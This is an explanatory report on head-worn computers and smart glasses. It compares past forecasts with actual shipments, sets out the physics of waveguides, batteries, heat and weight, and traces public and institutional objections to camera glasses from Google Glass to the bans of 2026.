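| | Oculus Rift, 2016 | Forecast for 2021 | Quest 2, 2020 | Quest 3, 2023 | Apple Vision Pro, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels per eye | 1,080 × 1,200 | About 4,000 × 4,000 | 1,832 × 1,920 | 2,064 × 2,208 | About 3,660 × 3,200 |
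| Pixels per degree | About 15 | 30 | About 20 | About 25 | About 34 |
| Field of view | About 100° | 140° | About 95° | About 110° | About 100° |
| Focus | Fixed | Variable | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Eye tracking | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Wireless | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Quest 2 was wireless and could track hands, but it missed every display target. A few specialist makers passed individual targets by 2021. Varjo, for example, sold a headset with eye tracking and a very sharp central image for several thousand dollars.

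The forecast had looked better halfway through the period. In 2018 Facebook showed a prototype called Half Dome, with a 140-degree view and variable focus. According to UploadVR's *Mixing Realities, True Haptics And Photorealistic Humans*, Abrash said it met two of the three display targets three years early and that the third, the sharper screen, would be "straightforward". He postponed most of the dates for consumer products by a year, to 2022.

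The opposite happened. The sharper screen reached buyers about three years late, in a headset that cost $3,500. None of the three later headsets in the table has the wide view or the variable focus, which the laboratory already had in 2018. Meta sold eye tracking in 2022 in the $1,500 Quest Pro, then left it out of the cheaper Quest 3. A working prototype was good evidence that a feature was possible, but it was little help in predicting when anyone would be able to buy it.

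In the 2018 talk, Abrash also said that everyone would already be wearing AR glasses if comfortable, socially acceptable ones with a personal assistant existed. Nobody can score this adoption forecast until such glasses exist.

### Smart glasses since 2025

The glasses that took off were simpler than the ones Abrash described, and analysts underestimated them. In September 2025 the research firm Omdia forecast that makers would ship 5.1 million AI glasses that year and more than 10 million in 2026. Omdia's *AI Glasses Market Poised to Hit 10 Million Units in 2026* defines AI glasses as head-worn devices, with or without a display, that use large language models to answer questions about the wearer's surroundings. CnTechPost's *Global AI glasses shipments surge as China market accelerates* reported that by March 2026 Omdia's count for 2025 was 8.7 million. The forecast ratio is 0.59, even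 though less than four months of the year remained when Omdia made the forecast.

IDC's same-year headset forecasts had ratios between 0.95 and 1.9, so a forecaster who learned from them would have lowered Omdia's figure and been further off. Assuming no change from 2024 would have given about 2 million, less than a quarter of the outcome.

The error came almost entirely from the second half of the year. Omdia's later growth figures imply that makers shipped about 1.9 million AI glasses in the first half of 2025, which left about 3.2 million of its forecast for the second half. They shipped about 6.8 million. As with the iPod, one company's product made the forecast wrong, since Meta shipped 7.4 million glasses in the year, more than Omdia had expected from all makers together. Cyprus Mail's *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market* (2026) attributes the growth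 to the Oakley and second-generation Ray-Ban models and to sales in new countries.

Omdia's research director, Jason Low, warned that worries about cameras and microphones, and resistance to wearing glasses all day, might keep AI glasses from spreading beyond early enthusiasts in the short term. Glasses without a display avoid several of the older obstacles, and in 2025 the remaining ones held back sales less than Omdia had allowed for.

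IDC came closer. TelecomLead's *Global AR/VR and Smart Glasses Shipments to Surge 39% in 2025* gives its forecast of 39% growth for headsets and smart glasses combined. Ubrani and Llamas report actual growth of 44.4%, so the ratio of forecast to actual shipments is about 0.96. The combined total could hide an error in the forecast for either kind of device.

| Forecaster | Years ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast ratio |
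|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2001 | 6 | Over 60% "carry or wear" a wireless device by 2007 | Probably over 80%, counting phones | Below 1 |
| IDC, 2001 | 4 | 15 million digital audio devices in 2005 | Over 30 million iPods alone | Under 0.5 |
| Credit Suisse, 2013 | 3 to 5 | $30 billion to $50 billion of wearables | About $33 billion in 2018 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| IDC, 2014 | 4 | Nearly 112 million wearables in 2018 | 125.3 million | 0.9 |
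| Gartner, 2018 | 4 | 80.2 million head-mounted displays in 2022 | 8.8 million by IDC's narrower count | 4 to 9 |
| IDC, 2025 | Under 1 | 39% growth in headsets and smart glasses | 44.4% | 0.96 |
| Omdia, September 2025 | Under 1 | 5.1 million AI glasses in 2025 | 8.7 million | 0.59 |

Omdia's forecast for AI glasses shipments in 2026 may turn out too high. In March 2026 it raised the forecast from over 10 million to over 15 million. Omdia's *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26* (2026) reported 4.2 million in the first half. Makers would have to ship 10.8 million in the second half to pass 15 million, about 58% more than a year earlier. Passing 10 million would take only 5.8 million, which is fewer than they shipped in the second half of 2025. The total for the year will probably fall between 10 million and 15 million.

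Growth appears to have slowed. IDC's count of display-less glasses rose 167% in the first quarter of 2026. It rose 54% in the second quarter, to 2.5 million, according to the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *IDC：二季度全球智能眼镜市场出货量同比增长35.3%* (2026). TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026) reports that shipments of glasses with audio or cameras fell 35.4% in China. EssilorLuxottica, which makes the Ray-Ban glasses with Meta, said in October that its wearables revenue had grown 20%, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). That revenue includes the company's hearing glasses. trend.at's *EssilorLuxottica im dritten Quartal mit mehr Umsatz* (2026) reports that sales of the Meta glasses slowed after a strong start to the year.

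Not every count shows a slowdown. Horne's *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year* (2026) reports that the category tracked by the research firm Counterpoint grew 263% in the first half of 2026. By Counterpoint's count, makers also shipped 22% more display-less glasses in that half than in the one before, while Omdia's numbers imply a drop of more than a third between the same two halves. For the first half of 2026, IDC's 4.7 million display-less glasses and Omdia's 4.2 million AI glasses are fairly close, so part of the disagreement must be about how many glasses makers shipped in 2025. EconoTimes' *AI Glasses Put Captions in View as Global Shipments Reach 4.2 Million* (2026) points out that shipment counts like these don't show how often buyers use features such as live captions or translation.

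Headset shipments fell in the first half of 2026 even as shipments of glasses grew. Sellers (2026), in *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in the first half of 2026*, reports that Omdia's count of headsets and display glasses, excluding AI glasses, fell to 1.9 million. Display glasses, most of which plug into a phone or another device, rose from 10.2% of that total to 25.8%, so headset shipments must have fallen by about half. Qiran Ju, an Omdia analyst, said that buyers were giving up some immersion for convenience. IDC's figures for the second quarter show a smaller fall in headsets, of 23.3%, to 548,000, compared with 505,000 display glasses shipped.

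## Why did optics, batteries and heat hold head-worn computers back?

Few of the glasses shipped in the first half of 2026 had a display, partly for physical reasons. Display glasses have to put a bright picture in front of the eye, run for hours, stay cool against the skin and weigh little more than ordinary glasses. Engineers can meet any one of these demands, but meeting them all at once is much harder because the screen, battery and processor share a few dozen grams and a few square centimetres of frame.

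### How the picture reaches the eye

A screen an inch from the eye is too close to focus on. Display glasses therefore put lenses in front of a tiny screen, so the light from each pixel leaves as a parallel beam at its own angle. The eye focuses parallel beams as it does light from far away, so the wearer sees a picture some distance ahead. The field of view is the angle the picture covers.

The wearer also has to see the room, so the beams must come off something transparent, called a combiner. The simplest combiner is a half-silvered mirror tilted in front of the eye, as in Sutherland's spectacles of the 1960s. It works well but takes up space. Suppose the mirror sits 20 mm from the eye, and the eye can move within a space 10 mm tall without losing the picture. A picture 20 degrees tall then needs a mirror 10 + 2 × 20 × tan 10°, or about 17 mm, tall, and a picture 50 degrees tall needs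 one about 29 mm tall. A mirror tilted at 45 degrees sticks out from the face as far as it is tall, so the larger one would look noticeably different from ordinary glasses.

The usual way around this is a waveguide, a thin slab of glass that carries light sideways inside the lens. The Meta Ray-Ban Display, launched in 2025, has one in front of the right eye. According to iFixit's teardown, *There’s Groundbreaking Waveguide Tech Inside Meta’s $800 AR Glasses*, the right arm holds a projector in which an array of tiny lenses blends light from red, green and blue LEDs. The light bounces off a chip with 600 × 600 pixels, each a small mirror under a layer of liquid crystal. The crystal twists the light's polarisation (the direction in which it vibrates), and a filter uses that twist to separate bright pixels from dark ones.

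A mirror near the corner of the lens sends the picture into the glass, where it bounces between the two faces without escaping. A column of partial mirrors along the edge copies the beam vertically. The copies then cross the lens to a second set of partial mirrors, each of which reflects about 5% of the light towards the eye and lets the rest through.

A single beam would be only a few millimetres wide, so the picture would vanish whenever the eye turned or the glasses slipped. *Waveguide holography for 3D augmented reality glasses* explains that a waveguide repeats the beam many times across the lens, so that a copy still reaches the pupil when the eye or glasses move. Engineers call the region from which the eye can see the picture the eyebox, and it's typically about 10 mm across, according to the 2021 review *Augmented reality and virtual reality displays*.

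### How much light is lost

Most of the projector's light never enters the eye. Guttag (2025), in *Meta Ray-Ban Display Part 1*, reports measurements that the display engineer Radu Reit made after removing the waveguide from a pair of these glasses. The projector put out about 1 lumen, a measure of total light. With the waveguide in place, Guttag measured about 5,000 nits, a measure of how bright the picture looks. (Most laptop screens reach 300 to 600 nits.)

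The light entering the eye equals the picture's brightness times the area of the pupil times the solid angle the picture fills. For a pupil 3 mm across and a square picture measuring 20 degrees from corner to corner, as Meta's does, that is 5,000 nits × 0.0000071 m² × 0.061 steradians, or about 0.002 lumens. About 0.2% of the light leaving the projector therefore enters the eye.

Some of this waste comes from having a large eyebox. A 3 mm pupil covers about 7 square millimetres and an eyebox 10 mm square covers 100, so even with a perfect waveguide, 93% of the light would miss the pupil. A smaller eyebox would make the picture brighter for the same power, but the glasses would fit fewer faces and the picture would disappear more easily.

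The rest of the loss happens inside the glass. Most display glasses have used diffractive waveguides, which steer light with microscopic gratings instead of mirrors. Ding, Gu and colleagues (2024) trace four causes of loss in them in *Breaking the in-coupling efficiency limit in waveguide-based AR displays*. The glass absorbs some light, which can travel 50 mm as it zigzags through a 1 mm slab. One glass they describe absorbs about 23% of the blue light this way. The gratings also copy the beam into places where the eye won't look. They handle only a limited range of angles and colours well, so designers accept lower efficiency in exchange for an even picture. Some light also leaks back out where it enters.

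A thinner waveguide isn't simply better, because it leaks more light at the entrance. Light bouncing through a slab of thickness t, at an angle θ from the perpendicular, lands on the same face again after a distance of 2t × tan θ, or about 2.4 mm in a 1 mm slab at 50 degrees. If the incoming beam is narrower than this distance, its copies leave gaps and the picture disappears at some eye positions. If the beam is wider, part of it hits the entrance grating a second time, and the grating sends much of that light back out. Halving the thickness halves the distance and worsens the leak. Ding and colleagues calculate that a one-colour waveguide with a 70-degree field of view can lose over 70% of the light at the picture's edge this way.

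A wider field of view also spreads the light more thinly and requires each kind of grating to work over more angles. Ding and colleagues cite two full-colour waveguides that the equipment maker Applied Materials showed in 2024. The one with a 20-degree field gave 4,500 nits per lumen, while the one with a 30-degree field gave 1,300, less than a third as much. Ding and colleagues put their efficiencies at about 10% and 3%, respectively.

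Waveguides have improved a lot, though less than the raw figures imply. The 2021 review gave 50 to 200 nits per lumen as typical for diffractive waveguides, with fields of about 50 degrees. Applied Materials' 4,500 nits per lumen is at least 22 times better, but it covers a much smaller picture. Spread over 50 degrees, the same light would give about 720 nits per lumen, an improvement of 4 to 14 times.

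Meta's waveguide uses mirrors instead of gratings and appears to be supplied by Lumus, an Israeli company. Guttag puts Lumus waveguides at three to seven times the efficiency of gratings for the same field of view and eyebox. They also send less light outwards. Guttag measured the glow visible from outside at about 1.5% of the brightness reaching the eye, compared with 50% to 100% for typical gratings. They are hard to make because the manufacturer has to stack coated sheets of glass, saw the stack diagonally and grind the slices precisely.

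Researchers are still finding ways to improve gratings too. Ding and colleagues simulated an entrance grating that would double the light entering a waveguide with a 50-degree field. Optica's *Metasurfaces Show Promise in Boosting AR Image Clarity and Brightness* describes another new design, which had a measured average efficiency of 30% across a 20-degree field. Both results are for a single component, and the finished lens will also lose light at its other components.

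### Reading a display in sunlight

Unlike a phone screen, a see-through display can't block what is behind it. It can only add light to the view, so it can't show black, and its picture is harder to see against a bright background. If the background's brightness is B and the display adds D, the contrast is (B + D)/B.

Guttag considers 2:1 the minimum contrast for reading and about 8:1 necessary for telling colours apart reasonably well. He puts sunlit grass at around 2,500 nits and sunlit concrete at up to 10,000. Readable text therefore needs a display of 2,500 nits over grass and 10,000 over concrete, while good colour needs 17,500 and 70,000. At its maximum of 5,000 nits, Meta's display gets a contrast of 3:1 over grass but only 1.5:1 over concrete.

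However, TechRadar's *I wore Meta Ray-Ban Display glasses* reports that the reviewer could clearly make out the whole interface in direct sunlight. The lenses probably explain much of that, because they darken outdoors. If a darkened lens lets through 20% of the outside light, the concrete drops to 2,000 nits and the contrast rises to 3.5:1. Darkening the lenses uses much less power than brightening the picture and avoids the extra heat, but the wearer has to accept sunglasses.

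### Batteries

Starner thought in 2001 that power was perhaps the most limiting factor in mobile technology, and advised designers of small devices to choose the largest acceptable battery before designing anything else. Between 1990 and about 2000, high-end laptop processors became about 393 times faster and laptop disks came to hold about 1,200 times as much, but batteries came to store only about 2.7 times as much energy per kilogram.

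Starner's target was a computer that would run for 16 hours and recharge while its owner slept. That is hard to achieve with a battery light enough for glasses. If a 5-gram cell stored 250 watt-hours per kilogram, it would hold 0.005 × 250 = 1.25 watt-hours, enough to run a 1-watt device for 75 minutes. To last 16 hours, the device could draw no more than 1.25 ÷ 16 watts, or about 78 milliwatts, which is 1/12.8 of the assumed draw.

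At the 1990s pace of 2.7-fold per decade, battery progress alone would close that 12.8-fold gap in about 26 years. But the 1990s were unusually good for batteries. Laptop makers went from nickel-cadmium to nickel-metal-hydride and then to lithium-ion, which they still use. A good cell stored roughly 150 watt-hours per kilogram in 2000 and stores roughly 250 to 300 today. If capacity per kilogram doubled every 25 years, batteries would take about 90 years to close the gap.

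Most of the progress has therefore had to come from devices that need less power. Guttag reports Reit's estimate, based on battery life, that the Meta Ray-Ban Display draws about 0.38 watts with the display and audio running. iFixit found a 0.96 watt-hour battery inside, which would last two and a half hours at that rate. The expected battery life is about six hours of mixed use, so the average draw must be about 0.16 watts, and the display must be off much of the time.

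The camera uses more power than the display. Taking photos raises the power draw to about 1 watt, and filming raises it to 1.7 watts, which empties the battery in 34 minutes. Leaving out the display, as most smart glasses do, therefore removes a steady load but not the largest one. Glasses without a display last longer mainly because people film in short bursts. Meta says its second-generation Ray-Ban glasses last up to eight hours with typical use.

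For light use, the remaining gap is smaller than the worked example suggests. At an average of 0.16 watts, a 16-hour day takes about 2.6 watt-hours. At 250 watt-hours per kilogram, a battery holding that much would weigh about 10 grams, about 6 grams more than one the size of Meta's. Keeping the display on all day would take a battery of about 24 grams. Very small cells usually store less energy per gram than large ones, so the real weights would be higher. The extra 6 grams for light use would all have to go into the arms, which are already the thickest part of the glasses.

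Starner also considered collecting energy from the surroundings. He estimated that rigid solar panels aimed at the sun could average about 50 watts per square metre outdoors. At that rate, 30 square centimetres of panel across the outer faces of both arms would collect 0.15 watts, close to what Meta's glasses use on average. But the arms don't face the sun, and the wearer spends most of the day indoors, where there's far less light.

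### Heat against the skin

Nearly all the energy that leaves the battery ends up as heat. Starner and Maguire (1999), in *Heat dissipation in wearable computers aided by thermal coupling with the user*, calculated how much heat a wearable computer can shed. They modelled a forearm sleeve with a surface area of 0.063 square metres on a humid day at 31 °C. They capped its surface temperature at 41.5 °C, based on medical studies of prolonged heating.

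Still air carries away 2.68 × 10.5^0.25 watts per square metre per degree, where 10.5 is the temperature difference in degrees. That comes to 3.2 watts over the whole sleeve. The sleeve also radiates 3.4 watts, so it can shed 6.6 watts in total.

Starner and Maguire also proposed using the arm as a radiator. Warm skin draws more blood, which carries heat away into the body. Their model of the forearm's blood vessels predicted that the arm could absorb another 28 watts. They tested this by having one man hold a forearm in a bath of warm water, then comparing how fast that bath and an identical one without an arm cooled. After they corrected for the arm covering part of the water, the arm removed about 23 watts at 41.5 °C. The model gave 22 watts once they allowed for the muscle warming up too. The evidence is thin because they tested only one man and adjusted the model after the test, but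 the result fitted earlier studies of blood flow. They concluded that a forearm computer could run at up to 30 watts.

Glasses can't pass as much heat into the body as the sleeve can. They touch the head only at the nose and around the ears, and as Starner and Maguire point out, hair blocks heat from reaching the skin. Glasses must therefore lose most of their heat to the air, although the head does get better airflow than most of the body. Without passing heat into the arm, the sleeve sheds about 10 milliwatts per square centimetre. At that rate, a pair of glasses with 50 square centimetres of exposed surface near its electronics can shed only about half a watt.

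That estimate is generous because it allows 41.5 °C beside the eye, which few people would tolerate all day. Starner and Maguire's own table lists skin temperatures of 35 to 39 °C as hot and 41 to 43 °C as the threshold of burning pain. If the frame has to stay below 37 °C, the same equations allow only about 0.28 watts on the 31-degree day, less than Meta's glasses use with the display on. In a room at 21 °C, they allow about 0.8 watts. The true limits are probably higher, since small objects lose heat somewhat faster than these equations assume and walking also cools the frame. Filming at 1.7 watts is still well beyond them, but glasses can do it for a few minutes because the frame takes time to warm up.

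### Weight

Ball describes a broad consensus that people will tolerate a headset of about 300 to 700 grams, depending on its purpose and how long they wear it. Glasses for all-day wear have to weigh less than about 150 grams, and ordinary glasses weigh 15 to 40. These are rules of thumb, and 150 grams may be too generous a limit. In *'136 grams is not for all-day wearing'* (England, 2026), Jian Ouyang, the technology chief of the smart-glasses maker Even Realities, says a rival's new glasses are too heavy to wear all day. Ouyang's company sells competing glasses, but his complaint is plausible because the weight rests on the nose and ears.

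*WL-Headset Law* (Wang and Liang, 2026) cites an experiment in which both the weight and the balance of a headset affected how tired people became during a shooting task. Designers therefore have a reason to improve balance by putting the battery behind the head, which is practical for a headset with a strap but not for a pair of glasses.

### How the limits compound

A maker might want a larger picture that is as bright as Meta's. Lumus has an 11-gram waveguide module that has a 30-degree field of view and produces over 8,000 nits per watt, according to the German technology site heise. At 8,000 nits per watt, a brightness of 5,000 nits takes about 0.6 watts. The table scales that figure by picture area and assumes one eye, six hours at full brightness and a battery that stores 250 watt-hours per kilogram.

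| Field of view | Power for 5,000 nits | Battery weight for six hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 0.28 W | 7 g |
| 30° | 0.63 W | 15 g |
| 50° | 1.7 W | 42 g |

At a 50-degree field of view, the battery for one eye's display weighs more than most ordinary glasses, and the display alone produces over three times the half watt of heat that the frame can shed. Adding a display for the second eye doubles both the battery weight and the heat. The actual figures for a wide picture would be higher still, because wider waveguides lose a larger share of their light. Nobody needs 5,000 nits indoors, though, and a display that dims itself in a dark room uses far less power. The weight and heat limits are therefore hardest to meet in glasses worn outdoors, where they were supposed to replace the phone.

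Headsets face the same trade-off. In Ball's comparison of Meta's Quest 2 and Quest Pro, the Pro added eye tracking, face tracking, colour cameras and a sharper screen, but it weighed 700 grams instead of 500, and its battery lasted two hours instead of three.

Designers can work around these limits by moving the battery and processor into a pocket unit or a phone, or by using a less demanding display. The first option makes the glasses lighter and moves heat away from the face, but the wearer has to carry a second device and usually a cable.

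### What display glasses achieve in 2026

Meta chose a less demanding display for its 69-gram glasses, which show a picture to one eye only. The field of view is 20 degrees, about the size of a small tablet at arm's length, and Guttag found that most apps use 16 degrees or less. The nominal resolution is 42 pixels per degree, compared with about 60 for normal eyesight, but Guttag judged the picture slightly soft, closer to 400 × 400 pixels than the stated 600 × 600.

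Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave its Specs a larger field of view than Meta's glasses. Snap's *Introducing SPECS Augmented Reality Glasses* lists it as 51 degrees, about six and a half times the area of Meta's, with the computer and battery inside the frame. The glasses weigh 132 or 136 grams, depending on size. Road to VR's *Snap Reveals Next-gen Specs AR Glasses, Priced at $2,200* reports that they are about 40% lighter than the previous version and that their lenses can darken in ten seconds for outdoor use.

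| | Meta Ray-Ban Display | Snap Specs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 69 g | 132 or 136 g |
| Field of view | 20° | 51° |
| Rated battery life, mixed use | About 6 hours | Up to 4 hours |
| Continuous use | About 2.5 hours with display and audio | 45 minutes of augmented reality |

The 45 minutes comes from Tom's Guide's *Snap Specs review*, published in December 2026. The reviewer found the glasses surprisingly comfortable but the arms very chunky. Snap supplies a charging case that extends the battery life to around 20 hours, but the wearer has to take the glasses off to use it, which is a serious inconvenience for anyone who needs glasses to see.

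Neither product is an all-day computer, although both are much closer to being one than anything on sale ten years ago. Wang and Liang collected the specifications of 241 headsets and glasses from 2016 to 2026. After allowing for the type of device, they found that weight fell by 6.5% a year. Resolution, in pixels per degree, rose by 7.4% a year among devices of the same type and weight. At these rates, weight halves and resolution doubles in about ten years. If weight keeps falling at this rate, glasses like Meta's will reach 30 grams, a typical weight for ordinary glasses, around 2037, and glasses like Snap's will reach it in the late 2040s.

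Wang and Liang project that the average 30-gram device will reach 60 pixels per degree around 2035. The trend is uncertain because only 66 of the 241 devices had official resolution figures, and they estimated the rest. Their method had an average error of 3.2% when they tested it on manufacturers whose devices weren't used to fit it. The sample also includes prototypes and products that companies had only announced. The weights leave out any battery or processor that the wearer carries elsewhere, so glasses tethered to a phone seem lighter than the full system. The projection also leaves out brightness and battery life, so a device could meet it in 2035 and still be unreadable in sunlight or run out of power by midday.

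## Why did people refuse to wear head-worn computers, or object to others wearing them?

Better optics and batteries would remove only some of the reasons people have rejected head-worn computers. Some people who tried one thought it made them look foolish, or it gave them a headache. Others didn't want one and objected when a stranger with a camera beside one eye sat down near them. A manufacturer can overcome wearers' reluctance by making a product they like better, but this doesn't address the objections of bystanders, because they aren't its customers.

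Glasses that look ordinary spare the wearer some embarrassment, but they can make other people's objections worse because the camera is harder to notice.

### Google Glass, 2012 to 2015

Google announced Glass in April 2012 and delivered the first units a year later, after objections had already begun. In March 2013 the 5 Point Café, a bar in Seattle, announced that it would not allow Glass inside. Its owner admitted that the ban was partly a joke, but also said that customers didn't want to be secretly filmed there.

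In mid-2013 Google barred face-recognition apps from Glass, which *Information Disclosure Concerns in the Age of Wearable Computing* (2017) describes as a response to public discomfort. But in February 2014 a woman said that customers in a San Francisco bar had attacked her for wearing Glass, and some bars in the city then banned the device. That October, the trade bodies for American film studios and cinemas banned it from screenings, though they were more worried about piracy than privacy.

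The market research firm GfK had people try Glass that summer. Its *GoogleGlass but what are people going to say* (2014) reports that one tester took the device off before taking his son to the paddling pools in a local park because he feared what other parents would think. None of the testers dared to wear it into a public toilet. "Glasshole" had begun as a name for inconsiderate users, but by then people increasingly applied it to anyone who owned the device. Google had published a list of dos and don'ts that told owners to ask permission and not to be creepy or rude, but the name still spread.

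The father at the paddling pool had no complaint about the device itself, but took it off because of the bystanders' objection. Google opened sales to any adult in the United States in May 2014. On 15 January 2015 it announced that it would stop selling that version on 19 January.

It is hard to say how much of this failure was social. Glass was also expensive and had a short battery life, and Google never sold a version without the camera, which would have been the obvious test. Google did go on selling Glass to businesses from 2017 until 2023. On a factory floor, the employer decides who wears the glasses, and colleagues know what they are for. These sales fit the view that strangers' reactions were a large part of the problem, but a business can also justify a price that a consumer can't.

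### The Army's headset

Several of these complications don't apply to the US Army's headset programme, because soldiers don't pay for their equipment, choose it for its looks or wear it on social occasions. In March 2021 the Army announced a contract with Microsoft, worth up to $21.88 billion over ten years, for as many as 120,000 headsets based on Microsoft's HoloLens. The headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System, was meant to show the wearer maps, night vision and the positions of other soldiers.

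The Defense Department's inspector general audited the programme in April 2022. The Army had surveyed soldiers who tried the headset but had never set a minimum level of user acceptance. The auditors warned that buying the headset without user acceptance could waste up to the full $21.88 billion on a system soldiers might not want to use.

A field test that year bore the warning out. The Pentagon's own testing office reported that most of the soldiers had at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, eyestrain, nausea, dizziness or a strained neck. Of those who felt discomfort, more than 80% felt it within three hours. Soldiers also disliked the headset's bulk, its narrow side vision and its poor picture in low light. (Headsets commonly cause nausea when the picture lags behind the wearer's head, and eyestrain when the eyes have to aim at one distance and focus at another.)

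The Army could order soldiers to wear Microsoft's headset, but it made them feel unwell. Congress refused most of the money the Army wanted for more headsets in 2023, and Microsoft had to redesign them. In 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to the defence company Anduril. Bystanders, price and fashion played no part in this, so discomfort alone can hold back a head-worn computer even after the buyer has signed a contract.

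### What bystanders told researchers

Some people were hostile to face-worn cameras before the first Glass was delivered. Steve Mann, an engineer who had worn computer eyewear of his own design for years, reported in 2012 that an employee at a McDonald's in Paris had assaulted him over it. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) mentions Mann's case but studies how ordinary people felt when somebody nearby wore such a device.

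Researchers used a mock-up, a pair of video glasses with a camera that didn't work. One researcher wore it into a café in Seattle, ordered and sat down to work. The other watched from another table and later approached customers for an interview. They held 12 sessions in eight cafés in the spring and summer of 2013, when Google Glass was reaching its first buyers. They interviewed 31 people, and only four of those they approached declined.

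Sixteen of the 31 people were indifferent to being around such glasses, 12 reacted negatively and one reacted positively. Six expressed more than one of these feelings. Seventeen said they would want the wearer to ask permission before recording, seven said no or didn't care, and seven gave no clear answer. About 70% of those who answered clearly therefore wanted the wearer to ask, including some who weren't upset by the glasses.

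People who were indifferent mostly compared the glasses to cameras they already knew. Ten thought the glasses were much like a phone, and five mentioned the security cameras that film them anyway. Those who thought the glasses were different consistently said that glasses can record more discreetly than other cameras, so bystanders may not know they are being recorded. Sixteen people made this point. One of them, a 20-year-old dance student, asked how she could tell whether the glasses were recording her conversation, and whether they blinked.

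Eleven people had not particularly noticed the glasses, even though the researchers picked customers who seemed likely to have noticed them and the mock-up was much more conspicuous than anything on sale today.

People also objected more in toilets, bedrooms and other people's homes, and some judged the wearer by appearance. A few feared being identified more than being filmed. A foster parent worried that somebody might recognise the children in a video, and a participant who worked in social services worried about victims of domestic violence whose former partners were looking for them.

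The counts are rough because the sample is small, it comes from a city with many technology workers, and the interviewers skipped anyone who looked too busy to interrupt. Denning and colleagues treat the numbers only as an indication. Koelle and colleagues (2015), in *Don't look at me that way!*, also measured attitudes scenario by scenario, first with a focus group of seven and then in a study of 38 people. They asked about the perspectives of both the wearer and the people nearby, since the same use of the glasses can look quite different to each.

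*Mind the Gap* (2026), a larger survey in China, presented the same situations to 232 people who wore camera glasses or might buy them and to 293 potential bystanders. The situations varied by place, from public to private, and by whether the other person was a stranger or an acquaintance. Bystanders wanted more information and stronger protection than wearers were willing to give. A better product won't close that gap by itself, because the measures bystanders want, such as a loud signal or a request for permission, are a nuisance to the buyer.

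### Ordinary frames with a small light

Meta and EssilorLuxottica dealt with wearers' reluctance more thoroughly than Google had when they launched their Ray-Ban glasses in September 2021. They put the electronics into existing Ray-Ban styles, such as the Wayfarer, so the wearer looked like someone in sunglasses. They also left out the display, which in Google Glass had been a block of glass in front of the eye, recognisable across a room. Customers could try on the frames and order prescription lenses at EssilorLuxottica's chains of opticians and sunglasses shops, so people who needed glasses anyway no longer had to wear an extra device on their faces.

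The look of smart glasses affects how others judge the wearer. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people viewed photographs of nurses and doctors wearing different models. The model affected how warm, competent and trustworthy the wearer seemed, though some of the differences shrank once the researchers controlled for the viewers' willingness to use technology.

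To alert bystanders, the makers added a small light on the front that comes on during recording, which is roughly what the dance student had asked about. Days after the launch, Irish and Italian data-protection regulators asked for evidence that the light was noticeable enough, and said the companies hadn't shown them any thorough field tests. The 2023 version had a larger light and wouldn't record if the wearer covered it.

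For *The connected gaze*, a study for the European Data Protection Board, Bruna (2026) interviewed 22 people between March and August 2026, seven of whom used smart glasses. To nearly all of them, "connected glasses" meant Meta's Ray-Bans. Users liked being able to film what they saw without taking out a phone and breaking the moment, and one was frustrated at having left the glasses at home before a walk on the beach. A former podiatrist pointed out how useful spoken descriptions of a scene are to people with impaired sight. The main themes of Bruna's summary include covert filming but not embarrassment, which dominated GfK's trial in 2014.

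### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The features that make filming with these glasses pleasant for the wearer also make it easy to hide. Some people have used them to record women and girls without their knowledge, and critics call them "pervert glasses". *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) acknowledges this while arguing against new restrictions. In October 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that a hobbyist was disabling the recording light for $60. Meta has since added a system that stops the camera if it detects tampering, but Ambrose notes that people sell accessories that block the light without triggering that system.

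Even a light that accurately shows when smart glasses are recording has limits. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, from November 2026, quotes privacy experts who point out that blind people can't see it and many others don't know what it means. People who do understand it may not feel safe confronting a stranger or their boss.

Google kept face recognition off Glass, but in 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers by combining Ray-Ban Meta glasses with a face-search website and public databases. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) describes how they found people's names, workplaces, relatives and home addresses, then confirmed some of the details by chatting to them. The glasses only supplied the picture, so a rule that Meta sets for its own apps would not have prevented this. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was working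 on its own face recognition.

Institutions started to act in numbers that summer:

| 2026 | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| July | New York State courts | Ban on recording eyewear in all 1,240 courts, for staff and lawyers as well as visitors |
| August | British restaurants, pubs and theatres | Bans by individual venues |
| October | Norway's government | Plan for a temporary ban in places such as parks and shopping centres |
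| November | UK government | Plan to ban them in schools; possible limits on sales to some users |
| November | Dutch consumer and digital-rights groups | Request to a court to halt sales |
| December | UK Parliament | Ban on wearable cameras across its site from 7 December |

These measures differ a lot in severity. Norway's would still allow private use and filming with consent (The Express Tribune, *Norway to propose temporary ban on AI glasses in some public places*, 2026). In New York, people must hand their glasses to court officers even if they are prescription frames (Constantin, *Smart glasses privacy reckoning*, 2026), whereas the British Parliament may make exceptions for medical reasons or disability (eNCA, *UK parliament bans smart glasses on its grounds*, 2026). The British ban covers camera badges and some earphones but not phones or current smartwatches (The Express Tribune,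 *Britain bans smart glasses from parliament*, 2026). A phone can film just as well, so officials evidently object to cameras that other people don't notice.

The objections have again begun to affect wearers. More than 70 people, including buyers of the glasses, have sued Meta in a dispute over intimate and sensitive images, according to The News International's *Smart glasses face bans over privacy concerns* (2026). Bell (2026), in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them*, reported in July that some owners were changing when or whether they wore theirs, which shipment counts would not show.

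Google is about to face this argument again, with glasses that go on sale on 10 December 2026. They have a tamper-resistant light, and when the wearer asks Google's AI agent about a scene, the software removes nearby faces from the picture before sending it, though faces stay in ordinary photos and videos. Google told CNN, in a report carried by KSL, that it has no plans for face recognition. It has also looked into alerting the phones of people nearby, which Denning and colleagues proposed in 2014. Juston Payne, who manages the product, thinks such an alert could make people feel less in control, because they would know about the camera but not what to do next.

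### Do people get used to it?

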